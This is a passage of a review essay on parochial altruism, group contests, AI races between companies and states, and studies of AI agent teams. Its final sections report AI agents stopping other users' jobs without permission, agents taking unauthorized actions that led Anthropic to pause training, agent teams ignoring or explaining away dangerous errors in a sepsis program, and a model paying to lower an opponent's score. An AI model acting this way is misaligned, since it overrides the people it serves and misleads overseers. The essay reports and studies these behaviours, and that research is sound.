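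More altruistic people were less parochial in four of the five studies, the opposite of what the phrase "parochial altruism" suggests. The correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.62 in size, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Böhm and colleagues consider them moderate enough to treat the traits as separate. Their case is weaker than it looks, because random error makes a correlation look smaller than it is, and the students' scores shifted when they repeated the choices two weeks later. If most of those shifts were error, the true correlation among the students would be between 0.7 and 0.9 in size.

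The traits were not correlated among Nyangatom men, which is the best evidence that they can vary independently. But almost all of these men were about equally parochial, so their parochialism could not have correlated strongly with any other trait.

The model also depends on both traits contributing to fighting, which two experiments tested. In the first, 193 fans of the fiercely rival football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 played the original game, which had only the harmful pool. In the second, 425 Democrats and Republicans played the version with both pools. The table expresses the results as differences between people 20 points apart on each measure, scaled to a 10-token endowment.

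| | Fans, harmful pool | Party supporters, harmful pool | Party supporters, harmless pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points more altruistic | +1.6 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| 20 points more parochial | +1.2 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

Altruism and parochialism both predicted harmful contributions in both studies, as assumed. But when people had a harmless way to help, altruism mainly predicted harmless help. Altruism, parochialism, age and gender together explained only 4 percent of the variation in what party supporters gave to the harmful pool, so most of the reasons for doing harm must be other ones.

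### What exposure to conflict does

If Choi and Bowles's model describes how people's preferences change, conflict should make people both more altruistic and more parochial. Böhm and colleagues compared 61 Nyangatom men who lived near the Kenyan border with 50 who lived several days' walk from any neighboring people. In the 18 months before the study, there were nine raids and 15 deaths in the border area and none in the interior. In the previous six months, 54 percent of the border men had taken part in a battle or raid, compared with 16 percent of the interior men.

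Men near the border were more generous to an unknown Nyangatom than men in the interior were, but no more parochial toward a hostile neighboring people. Men in the interior may have considered these neighbors just as much an enemy, even though they fought them less. Of the 111 men, 100 were "weakly parochial", meaning they favored their own side but did not sacrifice its gains to hurt the outsider.

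The last study therefore varied how much conflict people perceived. Each of 236 Americans considered five pairs of groups, such as Christians and Muslims or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters, then made the choices for the pairs they thought were most and least in conflict. They were slightly more parochial in the high-conflict pair, by about a seventh of a standard deviation, but their altruism did not change.

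Each of these studies confirmed a different half of the prediction. Neither establishes a cause, because more generous men may be more willing to live near the border and fight, and the pairs of groups differed in other ways besides the level of conflict.

Evidence from Belfast suggests the opposite about altruism. Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, repeated their donation experiment in two neighborhoods during and after riots over the flying of the Union flag, which began in December 2012. Average donations fell by about £1 during the riots. Gifts to people's own side fell the most, by £1.23, and recovered afterward.

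The fall in gifts to people's own side could be due to chance, since only 49 people took part before the riots and they were split among three kinds of recipient. But nothing suggests that the riots made people more generous to their own side. Silva and Mace point out that solidarity may not help a group win a dispute over flags or schools. The Nyangatom, by contrast, may depend on one another in the next raid.

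The American results cause a deeper problem for Choi and Bowles's model because the same person was more parochial in one pair of groups than in another, which the model does not allow. If people can be hostile to one enemy and trade with everyone else, they lose far less by being hostile than the model assumes, so hostility could spread more easily. But their hostility would then depend on how they see each group, and a model would have to explain what they respond to. A natural candidate is the threat that the other group poses.

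### Fear of what the other side will do

Columbus and colleagues tested the effect of threat with 973 American Democrats, who played the game with both pools against Republicans. Each participant had 100 units and made two decisions, one that applied if the Republicans' harmful contributions took effect and one that applied if chance canceled the harm.

| Average use of the 100 units | Republicans could do harm | Republicans could not do harm |
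|---|---|---|
| Kept | 43 | 45 |
| Harmless pool | 34 | 38 |
| Harmful pool | 22 | 17 |

The threat did not change how much people gave in total, but it shifted some of their giving to the harmful pool. Democrats who expected more harm from Republicans did more harm themselves when Republicans could do harm, but this expectation made no clear difference when Republicans could not. A fixed dislike of Republicans would not produce this pattern, since Republicans had the same ill will toward the participants in both cases.

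The researchers call this "parochial reciprocity", meaning that people retaliate against harm to their group, including harm they only anticipate. The researchers suggest it could have evolved because a reputation for toughness deters attackers, while attacking a peaceful neighbor invites revenge. According to an account they quote, Waorani people were reluctant to live with the fiercest warriors because of the danger of return raids.

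In the experiment, though, hurting the Republicans protected nobody, because both sides decided without seeing the other's choice and never met again. The participants may have acted from a habit that makes sense in repeated conflicts, or they may have wanted to keep their own group from ending up poorer than the other. The experiment shows that threat matters, but not whether people responded to it out of fear or a sense of fairness.

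Expectations about teammates mattered more than expectations about opponents. People who expected their fellow Democrats to give little to the harmful pool gave about 13 units to it, and those who expected them to give a lot gave about 27. They may have been conforming, or they may have assumed that others would act as they intended to. All the beliefs together explained 19 percent of the variation in harm, compared with 5 percent for people's concern for the two groups. People who cared more about fellow Democrats did no more harm, but those who cared less about Republicans did somewhat more.

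Böhm and colleagues found a small link between altruism and harm among party supporters. They did not measure beliefs, so part of that link may reflect what altruists expect of others. Columbus and colleagues, however, used measures on which selfish people score low on concern for both groups, a weakness that the newer method removes.

*What Makes People Go to War* (Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk, 2016) found that taking away the other group's ability to threaten led to full peace. In the later experiment by Columbus and colleagues, the Democrats still gave 17 units to the harmful pool when Republicans could not hurt them. Columbus and colleagues explain that the earlier experiment had removed the other group's decision altogether, whereas their Republicans could still show ill intent. Together, the results suggest that people react to hostile intentions as well as to danger.

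### Attack and defense

Attack-and-defense games separate the wish to gain from the wish to be safe by assigning them to different people. In the simplest version, an attacker and a defender each have 10 units and secretly decide how much to invest. Both lose whatever they invest. If the attacker invests more, the attacker takes everything the defender has left. Otherwise, the defender keeps it. For example, if the attacker invests 4 and the defender 3, the attacker ends up with 13 and the defender with nothing. If neither invests anything, both keep 10.

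De Dreu and Gross (2018) report in *Revisiting the form and function of conflict* that people invest less in attack than in defense, and that attacks often fail. They propose that groups can defend themselves through the loyalty that a threat arouses, but need institutions to motivate and coordinate members for an attack. The Turkana custom of beating and fining deserters would be one such institution.

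Group versions of the game support the part about attack. De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues (2022), in *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict*, review experiments in which people paid more readily to join attacks on another group after a bonding ritual, when they could punish free-riders, or when researchers had given them oxytocin. Attacks became more intense and more successful when people risked losing any money they had not invested, but defense did not increase.

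In these games, people put more into avoiding a loss than into inflicting one, which fits fear better than a general wish to hurt outsiders. Attacking is poor evidence of hatred because attackers stand to win the defenders' money, and defending is equally poor evidence of loyalty when a defender's own money is at risk.

### Compatriots, foreigners and groups in between

In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2024), almost 13,000 people in 51 countries played the attack-and-defense game one against one. As both attackers and defenders, they invested more against someone from their own country than against a foreigner or a stranger of unknown nationality. The average difference was small, between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation, but it went in the same direction in every country. Romano and colleagues had predicted that people would fight foreigners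 harder than compatriots, as we would expect if people were generally hostile to outsiders.

British samples gave similar results, although the difference in defense was not always clear. In Kenya, people defended themselves more strongly against members of their own ethnic group than against members of other groups, but attacked both about equally. A history of violence between the groups, such as that between the Luo and Kikuyu, made no difference.

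In one of the British studies, the same people entrusted more money to compatriots than to foreigners, and returned more to them. How much more a person trusted compatriots than foreigners was unrelated to how hard they fought compatriots. Those who saw compatriots as competitors for scarce resources fought them harder, which suggests one reason people might both trust and fight their neighbors.

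This is strong evidence against a general urge to compete harder with outsiders, but we can learn little from it about loyalty in war. The players had no teammates, so competing against a foreigner did nothing for their country. The groups were also nations and large ethnic groups, whose members are mostly strangers to one another.

In *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, Houf and Schwieren (2026) studied the many groups that are neither "us" nor "them", with 376 participants from two German universities. Participants rolled a die 60 times and allocated tokens to groups according to the result. Nobody could check the rolls, so participants could cheat to favor a group. The groups differed in how many features they shared with the participant, such as university or a preference for Klee or Kandinsky.

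Participants cheated in favor of their own group. They treated a group that shared one feature with them like complete outsiders. A group that shared two, including their university, received about what honest die rolls would have given it, but only in the second half of the experiment, after participants had reread the instructions. Every token went to one group at the expense of another, so the outsiders' losses show favoritism rather than a wish to harm. Some versions of the experiment ran three years after the others, which makes comparisons between versions less certain.

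Such differences make it risky to generalize from any one pair of groups. Pisor and Ross (2023), in *Parochial altruism: What it is and why it varies*, conclude that the combination of favoritism and hostility varies widely between people, situations and groups, and that a study's design affects how much of it researchers report. Inequality may explain some of this variation. In two rural Colombian communities where Afrocolombian and Indigenous Emberá people live, how strongly people favor their own group seems to depend on how unequal they think the groups are.

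### How often people pay to harm

Spite is rare in these experiments. Böhm and colleagues collected 2,156 pairs of altruism and parochialism scores. "Strongly parochial" people would accept less for an insider in order to leave an outsider further behind. At most 6 percent of the pairs can be of this type, because four other combinations account for 94 percent.

The 17 units that Democrats gave to the harmful pool without any threat do not clearly support a higher estimate, because giving to that pool cost no more than giving to the harmless one. Even a faint dislike of Republicans was enough reason to choose the harmful pool, and people who did not care about Republicans either way may have given to both.

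Clearer cases involve a real sacrifice. De Dreu and colleagues describe an experiment in which male football fans could reject a rival fan's offer to share money, leaving both with nothing. Fans with higher testosterone were more likely to reject even fair offers. Romano and colleagues let members of newly formed groups pay to reduce other people's earnings by three times what they paid. People were harsher toward outsiders than insiders when the target ranked above them, but the reverse was true when the target ranked below them. Concern about their own rank seems to explain this better than hatred of the other group.

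A few spiteful people can still have a large effect on a contest. Suppose one of the six people in the running example puts a weight of −1 on each rival's payoff, the others are selfish, and everyone knows this. The spiteful member spends about 38, the two teammates stop contributing, and the three rivals spend about 10 in total. Expected payoffs fall from 25 to about 10 for the spiteful member and to about 9 for each rival. If 6 percent of people were this spiteful, about one in six three-person groups would contain at least one of them.

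## AI companies and states as rival coalitions

A few executives at an AI company can commit billions of dollars of other people's money, so their loyalties and fears may matter more than those of any member of a laboratory team. How well the group-contest model fits AI companies or their countries depends on who the members are, what they can win and who pays. The table's entries are inferences from the model, not research findings.

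| | AI companies | National blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Executives, employees, shareholders | Companies, government agencies, citizens |
| Prize | Commercial leadership | Security and influence for all, profits for some |
| Who pays | Shareholders and lenders | Companies and taxpayers |
| What rivals share too | Published research, any catastrophe | Published research, any catastrophe |
| What others copy from the successful | Products, methods, company norms | Policies |

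A company is more like a single contestant than a group of volunteers, because its managers set the budget and pay employees for their effort, so it depends less on their loyalty. Suppose each company or bloc acts as a single contestant in a lottery contest, and contestants copy only each other. The small-population effect that Schaffer described would raise spending by half among three companies and double it between two blocs. But this requires repeated rounds in which contestants copy whoever did better, and a race for one decisive prize might have only one round.

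A national bloc is closer to a real group, because its companies look after their own profits while everyone in it shares its security.

### Early models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave an early model of teams racing to build the first AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward the other teams.

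Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s · e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The two effects balance when

s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. For µ = 2, the model's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

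| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely here, though extra teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Information increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners.

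Enmity in this model differs from out-group spite, because even a purely selfish company has an enmity of 1 if it gets nothing when a rival wins. Enmity above 1 would mean that a team preferred a disaster to a rival's success, a case that Armstrong and colleagues left out.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han and colleagues model companies that copy more successful strategies from one another instead of calculating the best one. Safe companies pay for precautions. Unsafe companies skip them and develop AI s times as fast (s now denotes speed), but with probability p they suffer a setback that harms only themselves.

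*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) gives two thresholds for p as its main result. Safety is better for the companies collectively if p is above 1 − 1/s, but imitation favors it only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). The second threshold is higher because an unsafe company that meets a safe one can take the whole prize. If unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When p is between these thresholds, corner-cutting spreads even though the companies would do better if they were all safe.

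Punishing every unsafe company reduces corner-cutting in this middle range, but it also blocks useful innovation where the risk is low. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing only companies that had voluntarily promised to be safe avoids that problem.

Researchers have since turned the race into a laboratory game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). In each round, two players choose between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and whoever is ahead at the end wins 100. Each unsafe step raises that player's risk of losing everything. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were more likely to take unsafe steps when they were behind.

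The same paper works out what self-interested players would do if each had to be always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players expect 59 each. Two unsafe players expect 68 · (1 − p) each, where p is now the risk for a player who is always unsafe, so both would do better if both were safe once p exceeds about 13 percent. But a self-interested player is unsafe whatever the other does until p reaches about 52 percent. Between 13 and 52 percent, cutting corners therefore harms both players, but it is not overspending. Between 52 and 92 percent, each player does best to match the other, so the outcome depends on what they expect of each other.

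### A contest with a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for commercial leadership as they work toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a lab's chances, and a lab one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, and slowing down gives safety research time to reduce that danger.

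Under a common rule for all three labs, another month of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered Gan's measure of cumulative danger by at least 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving profits later. For a lab deciding alone, the threshold is about 0.083. The lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, which triples the threshold to 0.0075, and the prospect of losing ground to its rivals adds another 0.075.

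| | Computing power used for capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | – | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps a lab win | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The model can't show whether real labs overspend. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for research. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that self-interested labs would choose exactly that amount, which makes the racing pace the self-interested benchmark by construction. The gap between 18 and 69 months shows how much harm self-interest could do under these assumptions, without spite or loyalty.

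Free-riding reduces waste in the basic contest, but it is harmful among AI labs, because those that free-ride on safety all move faster toward a shared danger.

In the main version of the model, having more labs also makes the race faster and more dangerous. Two labs would take 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, and four would take 15 months, with an 81 percent chance. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open releases come late and leave out some research, so they would remove only part of the incentive to race.

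### What the budgets show

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to data centers, leases and energy, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares the 2026 capital budgets that four of these companies gave in January and October.

| | Budget given in January | Budget given in October |
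|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |

Some investors worry that this spending is too high, and their fears helped wipe $1 trillion from the Nasdaq 100 stock index, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects even $220 billion to fall short of customers' demand for cloud computing. 金融界's *AI基建竞赛持续升温* (2026), a Chinese news report that covers Jassy's remarks, adds that the companies' longer-term commitments include unrelated items such as consumer hardware and content licenses.

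Data centers also provide services that people pay for, so high spending on them does not by itself show overspending. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centers and would earn back $90 billion from customers whether or not it led the industry. Only the other $10 billion is a bid for the lead. Judging whether that $10 billion was excessive would require knowing how much leadership is worth to the company and how much the extra money improved its chances.

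All four budgets rose during the year. We would expect this if each company were reacting to the others, but also if demand were growing for all of them. Budgets can also understate what a company puts into the contest. If it skips a month of safety testing to launch sooner, the risk does not appear in its accounts.

Effort in an AI race may enlarge the prize, since better models attract more customers. In Cheikbossian's models, selection favors less loyalty within groups when effort enlarges the prize than when effort destroys part of the prize. But a catastrophe would destroy the prize, so an AI race could be both productive and destructive. It is unclear which effect would dominate, or whether company norms change as those models assume.

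### Blocs whose members trade with the rival

Many American companies use technology from the rival bloc. In a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses from startups to Fortune 500 companies are increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. They choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, have used them for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

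The committees' chairmen fear that the country will come to depend on technology that serves Beijing's interests. They compare it to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Carriers bought that equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace it.

If the chairmen are right about the danger, these companies appear, under the group-contest model, to be free-riding on national security. For example, a company might save $1 million by using a Chinese model while adding $3 million in risk spread evenly across 1,000 companies. It would keep the whole saving and bear only $3,000 of the added risk. If the danger is small, the same choice is ordinary trade that benefits both sides. The companies' behavior fits either interpretation, but it shows that members of a bloc need not share their leaders' hostility to the other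 side.

China may face the reverse problem, since its companies profit from selling abroad but could hand useful technology to rivals. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the controls as a move to protect tools that Beijing considers vital to its security and its competition with Washington. The commerce ministry said they were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the controls are part of a wider revision that is routine and not aimed at any country.

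The draft controls allow much of the trade. They do not cover access through apps and websites or technology that is already public, and they simplify licensing for open-source exports. They are therefore weak evidence of parochialism in Choi and Bowles's sense, which means giving up peaceful exchange altogether.

### Who holds back, and why

Some developers have slowed down voluntarily. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions, and that OpenAI was the only leading lab to have revealed such a pause before. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both companies have slowed some releases but neither is stopping.

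In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

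Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research would continue. Both assessments could be right, because Anthropic might lose much of its lead over competitors in six weeks while the arrival of dangerous AI barely changes.

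Restraint could also serve a company's own interests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract talented people and competitors then copy those practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. This resembles cultural group selection by imitation, with safety as the norm that spreads. The evidence is the account of Amodei, who has an interest in the strategy's reputation.

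Others doubt that companies will restrain themselves enough. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Even sincere restraint may not be enough, because in Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down by less.

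Agreements among companies have not solved this problem so far. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document calling for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start." Gan points out that it has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster.

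### Does talk of a race create one?

Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

Both positions depend on what China intends. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the case for racing assumes that another country is racing or is likely to. They add that other countries have no urgent need to race if China has no plans to build artificial general intelligence quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would probably leave less time for alignment research and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on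 safety. A July 2025 White House plan nevertheless described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, which reports that the government has since become more cautious.

The laboratory race suggests that talk of a race could matter when racing is dangerous enough that each side does best to match the other. A government that announces a race then gives its rival a reason to join. In Columbus and colleagues' experiment, Democrats likewise did more harm when they expected more harm from Republicans. If racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, changing the language would make little difference. The effect of words is also hard to measure, since governments may talk most about a race when they are already in one.

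Models of national rivalry disagree about whether self-interest leads to an AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that fear of being overtaken can make both countries race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. It argues that voluntary pauses probably won't work because they don't change the payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A moratorium is easier to sustain if governments think even the winner would probably face a catastrophe.

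According to AsiaOne, the two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. In laboratory contests, talk between rivals often reduced spending, but not when the people talking had no way to get their teammates to go along. Any agreement to slow down would therefore also have to bind the companies on each side, which could profit by ignoring it.

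## Teams of AI agents in competition

AI developers increasingly use AI agents in teams. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that can also take actions such as running code or sending messages. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had around 10,000 agents working at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow.

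AI agents have no children who could inherit conquered territory, so the evolutionary arguments for loyalty and hostility do not apply to them directly. They might still favor their own side or harm the other because they learned to do so from human text, because they were instructed to take a side, or because developers trained them to beat other teams or copied the agents that did.

### What models learn from human text

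In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 language models write sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and used a separate program to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Among the models that could simply continue the text, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 percent higher after "They are". In human writing from the web collections that developers use to train such models, the figures were 68 and 70 percent.

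To test whether the training text causes the bias, the researchers further trained three families of models on posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The figure for solidarity rose from 86 to 361 percent, and the figure for hostility rose more, from 83 to 550 percent. When they removed the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the posts before training, the bias of the small model they tested stayed near its original level or fell below it.

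Models tuned to follow instructions or suit users' preferences, as most consumer chatbots are, generally showed less bias. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) found similar biases in Chinese. In that study, tuning often narrowed the gap between positive and negative sentences, but differences in toxic language persisted more.

Choices that require an agent to give something up, such as fighting for its group, are better evidence of group loyalty than a kind sentence about "us", which a model can write without any sacrifice.

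### Labels, costs and observed behavior

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models by placing agents in two groups with arbitrary names, much like the minimal groups psychologists use with people. In one task, an agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider and could keep none. For the 12 OpenAI models that responded strongly to the group label, the label typically widened the gap in favor of the insider by about 6 points. When agents could keep points for themselves, the effect fell to about 2 points.

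The agents' choices depended more on what they had seen others do than on group labels. Chen wrote ten-round histories for the agents to read, then measured how many more points they gave to an insider than to an outsider when they could also keep points for themselves.

| Model | Each group had favored itself | Everyone had split equally | The agent's group had favored the other |
|---|---|---|---|
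| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most models copied whichever norm they had seen, even one that favored the other group. Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward outsiders but hardly copied favoritism toward its own group. Chen concludes that the favoritism comes from conformity rather than a fixed preference for one's own side. If so, it can spread among agents as norms do among people, without selection.

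These results are not evidence of spite, because the agents were not competing for a prize and an agent that gave an outsider nothing kept more for itself. Chen also had one group exclude, blame and rob the other for five rounds. This had no general effect on favoritism, which rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1. Nor did an attack from outside reliably make agents loyal if they could escape it. When a neutral third group was available, every GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra agent whose group was under attack gave up 3 of its 10 points to switch groups, and most agents that left joined the neutral group.

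Labels can still do harm when an individual agent gives up nothing by following them. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 9 to 25 agents, running on models from several developers, that shared a goal such as electing a leader with three quarters of the votes. When the agents could see one another's model family, they split into factions by family, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent. The factions followed the visible labels even when the researchers shuffled them or replaced them with colors, and disappeared when the researchers hid them. No faction gained anything from the split. The factions do not necessarily reflect loyalty, because the agents had to agree on one candidate and the labels may have helped them guess whom others would support.

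There is less evidence of agents accepting a loss to hurt someone. *neuralFOMO* (2025) describes a game in which the model Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after the opponent made an aggressive move. That fits the definition of spite, but it is a single exchange between two individuals. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) attributes hostility between simulated groups of agents to realistic threats, meaning threats to things such as safety or resources.

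Refusals also complicate such measurements. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the model gpt-oss-120B refused up to 24 percent of requests to divide points between groups, though it refused far less often when the researchers gave it a personality to play. Measurements of a model's favoritism therefore include only the cases in which it divided the points.

### Instructions to win as a team

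In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) put agents in two rival teams of three, which played repeated prisoner's dilemmas one pair of agents at a time. Under the instructions, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 0 and the other got 5. All six agents in a tournament used the same small open-weight model, and the researchers ran each version five times per model.

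| Share of moves that were cooperative | No teams | Teams, only rivals play each other | Teams, everyone plays everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most when they played both teammates and rivals, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Tonini and Galke take this as evidence that competition between groups promotes cooperation within them, as some researchers believe it does among people.

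The agents could have produced the same result by following their instructions. Agents without teams were told to seek the highest personal score, those who met only rivals to seek the highest group score, and those who met everyone to seek both. Two teammates earn 6 points for their group if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. In any single round against a rival, an agent always earns more for its group by not cooperating. An agent trying only to raise its group's score could therefore cooperate with every teammate and no rival. Six of the 15 matches in the last version were between teammates, so if all matches were equally long, this agent would cooperate 40 percent of the time, close to Phi4's 43 percent. Cogito did not fit the pattern, but it also did worst on questions about the game.

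The experiment shows that some agents can follow an instruction to help their team win, but not that having a rival makes them loyal to their team. A better test would keep the instructions the same and change only whether a rival team exists.

Agents can also form groups without being assigned to them. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an incident in which about 700 of some 1,200 separately launched agents organized themselves on a shared message board and took on roles that nobody had designed.

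### Failures without a rival team

Two other studies from 2026 are about conflict and neglect among agents, but neither tests rivalry between groups. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different user. In one task, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent run jobs on a shared computing budget that was too small for all the jobs. When the agents could talk to one another, those running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent when a single agent served everyone. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent.

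Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had better overall results than runs of the same task without it, so the agents may have been making room for more valuable work, even though the behavior looks hostile.

As the number of agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent. This resembles free-riding in large groups, except that an inactive agent leaves its own user's jobs undone. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every size, which suggests that the main problem was coordination.

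In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), all the agents worked toward the same goals. A manager and eight programmers built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to balance catching nearly every case against keeping costs down. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two less capable models.

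Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program for dangerous errors, and more likely to ignore or explain away the errors they found. Each kept to its assigned part. A team of AI agents can neglect a shared danger even without pressure from competitors. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that had the authority to fix any part of the program.

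### What the reward counts

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to take actions that lead to a higher reward. An agent has no payoff until someone defines one, so the designer of the reward in effect sets the weights a and s. In the running example, suppose each of the six agents has a different owner, who pays for the agent's effort and receives 60 if the agent's team wins. The contest model gives the effort that each kind of reward would produce if training worked perfectly.

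| What the reward counts | Effort per agent | Average payoff per owner |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of all six owners | 0 | 30 |
| Payoff of the agent's own owner | 5 | 25 |
| Payoffs of the whole team | 15 | 15 |
| The team's payoffs minus the rivals' | 30 | 0 |
| Only whether the team wins | As much as the rules allow | Depends on the limit |

Rewarding the difference between the teams sets both weights to 1, which uses up the entire prize, as in the basic model. Rewarding only winning is even riskier, because it gives an agent no reason to save effort. If one company owned the whole team, however, an effort of 15 per agent would be in the company's interest, and only effort above that would be excessive.

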